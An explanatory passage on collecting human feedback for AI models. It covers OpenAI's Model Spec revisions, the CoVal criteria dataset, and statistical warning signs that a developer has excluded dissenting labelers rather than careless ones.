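In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had collected views from more than 1,000 people and used disagreements to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Some disagreements revealed unclear wording, and others became proposals for internal review. The company adopted some changes, postponed some, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible.

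OpenAI later released the reasons behind people's choices, as Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe in *CoVal*. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt, then rated and wrote criteria for a good answer. The researchers removed criteria that were unclear, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". They released a full version that keeps criteria that conflict with each other, and a shorter one with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the participants' dominant views, so a developer studying dissent should start with the full version.

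Information about excluded labelers is much harder to find. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets, but only two were available with both several labels per item and the responses of known careless labelers. Without those responses, outsiders can't check whether a company removed careless labelers or dissenting ones. A developer should keep the excluded labels, record the reason for each exclusion, and publish how the labels split before and after the exclusions.

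### Warning signs

The developer should compare the excluded people's labels with the majority label among the people who remain. Nine people flipping coins would produce 900 labels, which should match that majority about half the time, give or take three or four percentage points. If the excluded labels match it only 20% of the time, the developer has probably removed dissenters.

Several other patterns should make the developer stop and check:

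- The exclusions fall mostly on one country, gender or political group. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and that models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic responses. Losing one group can therefore change the model.
- Dissenters fail a particular known-answer question more often than other labelers. That question is probably contested.
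- Dissenters agree with the majority more in their last 50 comparisons than in their first 50. They may have learned that disagreement costs them work.
- The developer removes more than about 5% of labelers because of their labeling patterns alone, with no evidence from repeats or known-answer questions.
- Agreement rises sharply after a change to the instructions, but labelers' private preferences stay the same. The new instructions have probably told labelers which side to take.
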